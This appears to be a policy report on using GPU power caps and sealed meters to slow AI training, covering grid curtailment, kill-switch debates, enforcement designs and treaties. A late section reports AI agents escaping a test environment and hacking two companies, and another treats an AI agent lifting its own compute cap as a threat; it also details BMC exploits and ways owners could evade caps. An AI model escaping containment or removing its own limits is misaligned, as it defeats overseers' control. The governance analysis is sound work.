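Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers electricity customers that use 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility reduce their power when ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, orders emergency cuts to prevent a wider collapse. ERCOT may also direct large sites with backup generators to run them or reduce demand when such an emergency approaches. A separate, voluntary program pays large customers to reduce demand ahead of a shortage.

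The law's remote disconnection, which opponents nicknamed a "kill switch", is a poor tool for limiting AI because it applies only in grid emergencies. Before the law, ERCOT had last ordered cuts of this kind during the winter storm of February 2021. Emergency disconnection also gives the owner no fine control over speed, although an owner with some warning could cap the GPUs to stay within a reduced supply.

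PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, proposed in August 2025 to put some large new customers on standby service whether they agreed or not. Data-center companies objected, and PJM dropped the compulsory part on October 1. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, Amazon, Google and Microsoft then supported a voluntary program of 24 to 100 hours a year, and wanted sites to run backup generators before PJM cut anyone off. In January 2026, PJM's board returned to a milder version, under which new large customers that do not bring their own power supply would face earlier power cuts.

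In September 2025, the Southwest Power Pool, which covers a group of central states, approved a 90-day process for studying large customers that bring their own generation. It postponed a related plan to connect customers faster if they accepted defined power cuts.

Such programs would reduce computation only slightly. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a Duke University estimate that the US grid could take on 98 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers cut their annual use by 0.5%, which is equivalent to 44 hours of complete shutdown. Even if all 44 hours fell within the 29-day training run used as an example earlier, the run would finish less than two days late, or on time if the site switched to its diesel generators.

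### The Phoenix trial and its successors

Emerald AI, the company behind the H200 training measurements, tested a gentler form of curtailment in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. Its software controlled 256 GPUs in an Oracle data center and cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours when the local grid was near its peak. Users had labelled their jobs by how much delay was acceptable, and the software slowed or paused the more flexible jobs and protected the rest.

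If the cluster's speed fell in proportion to its power, the cluster lost about 45 minutes of computation during the test. The loss should be somewhat smaller with power caps.

The trial shows that software can turn a request from outside a data center into limits on individual jobs, using existing hardware. But Oracle let the software run, the users labelled their jobs, and nobody tried to evade the cut. An uncooperative owner could ignore the request or label its main training run as too urgent to slow.

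In October 2025, Emerald AI, Nvidia and several partners announced a larger installation built for this kind of flexibility, a 96-megawatt data center in Manassas, Virginia, planned to open in 2026. Companies take part mainly because they can connect to the grid sooner. The Foundation for American Innovation expects some of them to accept a small loss of use in exchange for an earlier start, but warns that open-ended cuts would make AI work impossible to plan. A permanent cap set by an authority would be the arrangement the industry likes least.

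### Sabotage and coercion

Anyone who can slow a data center remotely can also harm its owner, and the BMC is the most obvious way in.

Nvidia's security researchers studied BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that they found 18 vulnerabilities and built working attacks for nine. They could also get into the server's operating system from the BMC. AMI worked with them on fixes. Nvidia warns that attackers who take over a BMC can stay there for a long time and may be difficult or even impossible for owners to detect.

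Central management software makes the problem larger. Intel (2022) disclosed a flaw, rated 10.0 out of 10 for severity, in its Data Center Manager, which manages many servers from one place. Intel fixed it in version 4.1. A government system that could cap the servers of several companies would be an even more valuable target.

These weaknesses exist whether or not anyone uses power caps for regulation. Attackers who control a BMC can already turn servers off or attack the data on them, so being able to lower a power limit adds little to the damage they can do. But a lowered limit may be harder to notice. Enrico found a limit that he couldn't trace, and the owner of the 30 A100 servers couldn't explain why a third of them had a lower limit. Someone who slowed a few GPUs in a large synchronous training run could delay the whole run, and the owner might spend days looking for a hardware fault.

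Nvidia advises operators to put BMCs on isolated networks, never expose them to the internet, install fixes promptly and watch for changes in settings. This sensible advice conflicts with remote regulation, because a regulator setting limits remotely would need a connection into that isolated network. An authority that only read meters, or sent inspectors to check settings on site, would not create the same security risk.

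A legitimate controller could misuse a throttle too. A government could slow a foreign customer's data centers during a trade dispute, or threaten to. It could also favor one domestic company over another by granting it an exemption. Buyers who feared this might choose another country's chips, even if nobody ever used the control. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

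### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's case against kill switches a few days later in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025). Some American politicians and policy experts wanted chips that could report their location, and a few had suggested ways to disable them remotely. Reber argues that a switch built into the hardware is a permanent flaw, because criminals and hostile states could find it and the chip's owner could not remove it. Hospitals, banks and air-traffic systems use GPUs, so an attack on the switch could affect all of them.

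Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s for encrypted telephones and which gave the authorities a way to decrypt calls. Researchers found flaws in the design, and few people wanted to buy it. Reber accepts that phones have useful remote functions, such as locating or erasing a stolen device, but points out that these are optional and under the user's control. He compares a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

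Supporters of chip controls reply that most of their proposals are neither secret nor able to shut anything down. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that governance functions do not need hidden monitoring or insecure backdoors. Outside experts could look for flaws in an openly documented mechanism before anyone relied on it.

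In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers monitor their GPUs' power use and location. Nvidia said that customers install the software themselves and that the software cannot change a GPU's settings. Critics could take this as proof that remote checks are practical, though Nvidia could answer that it had kept to Reber's distinction, since the owner stays in control.

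A power cap on existing servers does not require a new switch in the chip, and an H100 capped at 200 watts keeps about a third of its training speed, so misuse of the cap alone would do less damage than a shutdown. This answers part of Reber's objection. But Reber accepts remote functions if the owner controls them, and an owner who controls a cap can remove it. Anyone who wants an enforced cap has to give another party some control, protect that party's access against thieves, and limit what the party may do with it.

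## Holding an unwilling owner to a cap

The owner of a server usually has every password that protects its power limits, so an enforced cap needs something the owner does not control. This could be a secret key that the server requires before it accepts a higher limit, or a meter that the owner can't reach without breaking a seal. Much of the technology exists, but an authority would have to put it together.

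### What an enforced cap needs

| Requirement | On installed hardware | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A limit locked to an outside key | BMCs rely on passwords and privilege levels | A firmware update or a replacement management card |
| Signed firmware that the owner cannot roll back | Modern Nvidia GPUs run only signed firmware; rollback protection varies by device | A firmware update, where the device supports it |
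| Proof of the current setting | Some accelerators can prove which firmware they run | A firmware update that adds the power limit to the proof |
| Independent metering | Owners and utilities have meters | Sealed meters that the authority trusts |
| Evidence of tampering | Most data centers have cameras | Seals, enclosures and inspections |

The outside key works through digital signatures. The authority signs each command with a secret key, and the server checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. Root rights and a BMC password would then not be enough to raise the limit.

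This lock depends on the firmware that checks the signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two protections that some devices already have. With Secure Boot, a device starts only if its manufacturer has signed the firmware. With rollback protection, it also rejects firmware whose version number is lower than the one stored in its secure memory, so the owner can't go back to firmware from before the lock existed. An owner can still defeat a cap by modifying the hardware or firmware. Petrie and Aarne therefore aim to make cheating not worthwhile for most owners, and they don't expect perfect security.

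A signed report of the firmware version shows that the lock is present, but not whether the limit is 350 watts or 700. The report would also have to include the limit, along with a fresh random number from the authority so that the owner can't resend an old report.

### A lock inside each server

At a site like Meta's, with 83,000 GPUs in about 41,500 servers, a lock could work as follows.

1. The server maker writes and signs BMC firmware with an extra GPU power limit that only the authority's key can raise.
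2. The owner installs the firmware on every server, and rollback protection blocks the old version.
3. The authority sends each server a signed limit of half the GPUs' maximum power, with an expiry date. If no new command arrives by then, the firmware drops to the lowest limit the GPUs accept, so cutting the connection doesn't help the owner.
4. Each server regularly returns a signed report of its firmware, limit and GPU serial numbers, and the authority compares it with a register of declared chips.
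5. Inspectors open a random sample of servers and check the seals.

The authority could also replace the BMC instead of updating it. Petrie and Aarne point out that in many newer servers the management controller is on a plug-in card that an operator can swap without changing the motherboard. These cards are built to a standard called DC-SCM, which Nvidia's NVL72 racks mostly follow. Petrie and Aarne warn that readings from such a card may be easier to falsify because the card isn't on the main data path. This is a serious drawback for a device that has to check what a GPU is computing, but a smaller one for a card that only has to set a power limit.

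The inspectors would not need to open many servers. Suppose capped servers run at 60% of full speed and the owner secretly removes the cap from a quarter of them. If those servers work on a separate job, the site's total speed rises to 70%. Inspectors who check 16 random servers have a 99% chance of picking at least one altered server. If the owner alters only 1% of the servers, the inspectors have to check about 300 for a 95% chance, but the site then gains less than half a percentage point of speed. These figures optimistically assume that an inspection always reveals tampering.

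The main obstacles come before the firmware lock is in place. Each server maker has to write the firmware and the owner has to install it, and GPU vendors may have to help. The lock also needs a route into the management network for remote commands, and attackers could exploit that route.

### A sealed meter at the supply

The second design leaves the servers alone.

1. The owner declares the site's chips and the power that everything else needs.
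2. Inspectors put a sealed meter on each of the 60 main switchboards and look for supplies that bypass the meters.
3. The authority sets a limit in megawatts, averaged over an hour.
4. The owner lowers the GPUs' power limits with its own software. Meta's controller, which Ardestani and colleagues call Dimmer, already does this when a switchboard or panel reaches 97% of its limit, so Meta would only have to enter a lower number.
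5. The meters send signed readings to the authority, which fines the owner or opens a breaker if the average is too high.
6. Inspectors return without notice to check the seals and wiring.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, supports metering the whole data center rather than each chip. A few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure the whole site, while precise metering of each chip could require redesigned servers with an extra part for each of the site's thousands of chips. Inspectors would also have to check for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

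With so few meters, the readings also include the other equipment, which draws about 50 of the Meta site's 150 megawatts. An authority that wanted the GPUs to run at half power might limit the site to 100 megawatts, 50 for the GPUs and 50 for the rest. If the owner then moved 10 megawatts of storage and CPU work to another building, the GPUs could draw 60 megawatts, a fifth more than intended. Cooling would also need less power, freeing some more for the GPUs. Even if the owner didn't cheat, a 10% error in the estimate for the other equipment would be 5 megawatts, enough to run about 4,200 GPUs at full power.

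### Hidden work behind an honest meter

A trustworthy meter measures energy, and the authority may care more about computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work an owner could hide from a verifier with perfect power readings. They assumed that the owner really does the work it declares. The limit on hidden work is then

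$$C_{\text{hidden}} \le \frac{E_{\text{unexplained}}}{r_{\min}}$$

where *E*<sub>unexplained</sub> is the energy that the verifier can't attribute with certainty to declared work or ordinary overhead, and *r*<sub>min</sub> is the least energy that a hidden operation can use.

Their measurements on an A100 left 41 watts of uncertainty about how much power the card draws apart from computing. In realistic pieces of a language model, each operation took at least 2.5 trillionths of a joule, so 41 watts could power up to 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> hidden operations per second, about 5% of the card's peak 16-bit speed. The uncertainty about the energy used by the declared work is much larger. Even when the verifier knew that this work used 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two, mostly with the data.

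Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work as a share of the work the machine could do in the declared number format over the same period. Each row in the table adds to the knowledge in the row above.

| What the verifier knows besides the power reading | Hidden work it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The declared work used 16-bit numbers | Up to 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work needs, from running it again under the same conditions | Up to 0.34 |
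| Any hidden work resembles the language-model pieces in the test | Up to 0.071 |
| The GPU was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold card | Up to 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It is an upper bound that real schedules may never reach, but the researchers built pairs of real runs with equal energy use in which one run hid up to 0.41. The figures in the lower rows are hard to achieve in practice because rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the GPU's clock speed, and no trustworthy way to observe it is ready for use. Without one, the bound stays near 1.

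The tests used one GPU model and its built-in energy counter. An outside meter would also measure cooling and conversion losses, which would increase the uncertainty. Nobody has yet extended the result to a whole site.

If the rule is a limit in watts, the authority doesn't need to know what the chips computed, because a power meter measures exactly what the rule restricts. But a power meter alone could not prove compliance with an agreement that allowed a site to answer users' questions but forbade it to train models.

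### Chips that nobody declared

Neither design covers a data center that the authority doesn't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of how governments could check and enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this the part of enforcement most likely to fail. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

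Satellite images work well for finding large data centers. One automated classifier found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building, while 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner tries to hide them.

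An owner whose 100,000 declared GPUs are capped at 60% of their full speed could make up the entire loss with 40,000 hidden GPUs at full power. The hidden GPUs could take over experiments, leaving the declared site free for the main training run. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips. Tracking works better for future chips than for the millions already sold.

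| | Lock in each server | Sealed meter at the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Devices to protect at the Meta site | About 41,500 | 60 |
| Preparation | New firmware or management cards | Meters, seals and inspections |
| Declared GPU that exceeds its limit | Missed until an inspection | Included in the total |
| Undeclared GPU inside the site | Runs without a cap | Included, if it uses the metered supply |
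| Other equipment | No effect on the GPUs' limit | Moving it elsewhere frees power for GPUs |
| Extra declared GPUs | Add computation | Have to share the same power |
| Undeclared site | Missed | Missed |

The meter looks like the better choice for a few very large sites. It is ready sooner, it covers undeclared GPUs in the same building, and it gives outsiders no way to control the servers. Locks make more sense where AI servers share an electricity supply with a lot of other equipment. An authority could use both at a sufficiently important site.

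### Power caps among the published proposals

No published proposal appears to name power capping as a means of enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, and a power cap is not among them. Five of the eight proposals include monitoring power consumption to find hidden data centers, and several also include measuring power inside declared sites to check how the chips are being used. These measurements would detect violations but would not slow the chips. Two proposals include limits on a chip's FLOP/s or numerical precision, which come closest to a cap. Four include kill switches, and three include firmware that needs a licence to keep the chip running.

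Petrie and Aarne describe such a licence as a fairly simple firmware change that requires a chip to get occasional permission to run from its manufacturer or a regulator. A small extension would make the licence an enforced cap by also setting how fast the chip may run.

The same report describes a larger idea called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A trusted "guarantee processor" checks what an accelerator does against agreed rules, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering or responds to it by disabling the chip. One option is to turn the BMC or its plug-in card into this processor. A guarantee processor would be much more selective than a power cap, because it could count the operations in a training run or approve one kind of work and block another. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version for existing chips in less than two years. Petrie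 and Aarne estimate that FlexHEG built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older hardware in frontier development.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a different use for records of chip activity. A data center would account for how its chips spent their time, and inspectors would check that the unexplained hours were too few for a forbidden training run. A power cap would make this easier, since a slower chip can do less in each unexplained hour.

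Power caps are probably missing from these proposals because they don't fit the proposed rules. Most of the rules concern the total computation in a training run, and a cap only makes the run take longer. Two of the eight proposals would also limit computing speed, one to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s and the other to 10<sup>20</sup>. The example cluster of 100,000 GPUs sustains 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. If its GPUs were H100s capped at 200 watts, which leaves about 32% of their speed, it would still reach 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup>, so the owner would have to turn some of them off to meet the stricter limit.

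*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), one of the eight, warns that limits on chip networking should be used only alongside measures that track or limit total computation over time. The same warning applies to power caps. Ma and Forzani, who designed finer controls for future GPUs, consider lowering the clock frequency a valid but coarse addition and note that the circuits for it already exist.

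### A voluntary slowdown

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). The blogger thezvi, who prints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers are asking for preparation, not a slowdown now. The signers don't agree on what the tools should be. One quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful, while another would like the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in.

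A company can slow itself down without an enforced cap by running fewer jobs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own training in July after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. The difficulty is that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each might accept a slower pace if all the others did too, but it gains by going faster whatever the others do.

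Sealed meters would let companies that had agreed to slow down see within hours if one of them went back to full power. The companies could start without new laws or chips, and the readings would reveal little about their research. The meters would not detect extra GPUs rented elsewhere, so the agreement would have to cover rented computing too. An agreement like this is probably the best use of a power cap, since the companies want to prove that they are complying and don't have to be forced.

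A developer might also want a cap that its own AI systems can't lift. Ma and Forzani count an AI agent with broad access to its host computer as a possible adversary. If the BMC is on a network the agent can't reach, a limit set through the BMC would be harder for the agent to remove than one set with nvidia-smi.

### Domestic regulation

A government can order its companies to cap their hardware and punish those that don't. Petrie and Aarne expect these companies to cheat only if they think they can hide it, and expect the risk of whistleblowers to limit a scheme to a few trusted employees. Larger schemes are still possible, as when dozens of Volkswagen employees helped the company deceive emissions testers. But secretly running tens of thousands of GPUs above their limit would leave traces in electricity bills, job records and the speed of the work, and many people could notice them.

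*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government could slow frontier development today, with little preparation, by restricting what companies use their computing for. In one option, companies would have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work, and auditors inside the companies would check compliance.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) develops this approach with the example of a company that spends 64% of its computing on making its models more capable and 19% on customers. Reallocation changes those shares to 19% and 51%. A power cap that cut everything to 60% of its speed would leave capability research with 38% of the original total and customers with 11%, so it would slow the dangerous research less than reallocation would and also make the service worse. Larsen and Dean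 roughly estimate that holding capability research to 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year.

A power cap would also fail the criteria that Fist, Khan and colleagues set in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want rules to target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A cap on every GPU in a company would restrict other development too, and would slow the spread of existing AI more than necessary.

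The argument for limiting watts rather than shares of computing is that watts are easier to check. An auditor who enforces shares has to decide whether each job counts as research, safety work or customer service, and companies would have good reason to mislabel jobs. Dean and Larsen concede on their proposal's website that basic auditing would not be robust enough for this, though they think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers audited reports of computing use necessary for nearly every form of pacing short of shutting off the GPUs. A limit on total power might be an exception, because an auditor could check it with a meter, without knowing what any job was for. But it would share the basic weakness he identifies, that a company can do forbidden work on chips nobody monitors.

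A government might therefore start with a power cap while it trains auditors, and relax the cap for companies that submit to a full audit. Cloud companies could apply caps to their customers immediately. But these caps would have the same limits that Ansari points out in cloud companies' other controls, since customers can move to a country with weaker rules and the controls don't cover computers that developers own.

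### A treaty between rivals

In a treaty between hostile governments, the owner is a state or is backed by one. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could put hundreds of specialists to work on a secret violation, and that it might build weaknesses into the equipment if it helped design it. A lock in every server would be hard to agree on, because neither side would want its rival to hold a key to its data centers. The firmware could require both governments to sign any increase in the cap, but either could then keep the other's machines slow after the treaty ended by refusing to sign.

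A meter that only reports readings requires less trust, and each side could examine or build part of it. Inspections are harder to accept, because inspectors must be able to look for other power supplies if the readings are to be of much use. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that such access can replace much of the technology that doesn't exist yet, if governments have the political will.

The two sides would also have to agree on a fair limit. Equal limits in megawatts would favor the country with more efficient chips, and limits in FLOP/s would be much harder to verify. A state that decided to break the treaty openly could expel the inspectors and return its GPUs to full power the same day. A cap is too weak to be the main restraint in a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it could be useful as an early step, in which both sides gain experience with meters and inspections at a few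 sites while the stakes are low.

### Exported chips

Exported hardware is the least promising case for enforcing a cap. The foreign owner controls the passwords, the building and the network, and its government may want the cap to fail. Without inspectors, a meter is useless, so enforcement depends entirely on firmware.

For chips already abroad, the vendor would have to persuade owners to install an update that slows their machines. It could withhold other updates from owners who refused, but their GPUs would keep working with the old firmware. Unshipped chips could leave the factory with a lower maximum or with licensing firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that stops pretending to comply could assign thousands of experts to defeating the restrictions, and that a flaw those experts found might be exploitable on its whole stock of chips.

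An exporting country can also take the simpler step of selling fewer chips, or chips that are slower by design, as US export rules already require for some destinations. If it sells a fast chip with a removable cap instead, the buyer gets the chip's full speed if the cap fails.

### Slow the chips or switch them off

The best argument for a power cap is that it can be put in place quickly. Owners can lower the power limits on most installed GPUs within days, and inspectors could add meters as they became available. FlexHEG retrofits are perhaps two years away, and new chips with built-in controls may take twice as long. A cap is also easy to reverse if the alarm proves false. Because hospitals and businesses keep their AI services under a cap, a government could impose one earlier, and on weaker evidence, than it could justify a shutdown. Even if the cap gained only a few months, auditors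 might learn in that time to check a better measure than power use.

The argument for switching chips off is that it requires no estimates. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) allows AI chips to run only to the extent that inspectors can verify that their use is permitted. Otherwise the chips must be powered off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat complete shutdown as the measure that remains reliable when monitoring leaves doubts, because one operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

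Metering is also much easier when the permitted power is close to zero. If a shut-down site the size of Meta's is allowed 1 megawatt for lighting and security, an owner who diverted all of it could run about 830 GPUs at full power. Under a 100-megawatt cap, the owner can legitimately run 83,000, and inspectors have to argue about what they are used for.

If governments believed that one more large training run could be catastrophic, they should have the chips switched off, since a capped cluster would still finish the run a few weeks later. If they wanted a slower pace and expected most owners to cooperate, a cap would do less harm than a shutdown. They could also combine the two by letting owners who admit inspectors run their chips under a cap and requiring owners who refuse to switch theirs off.
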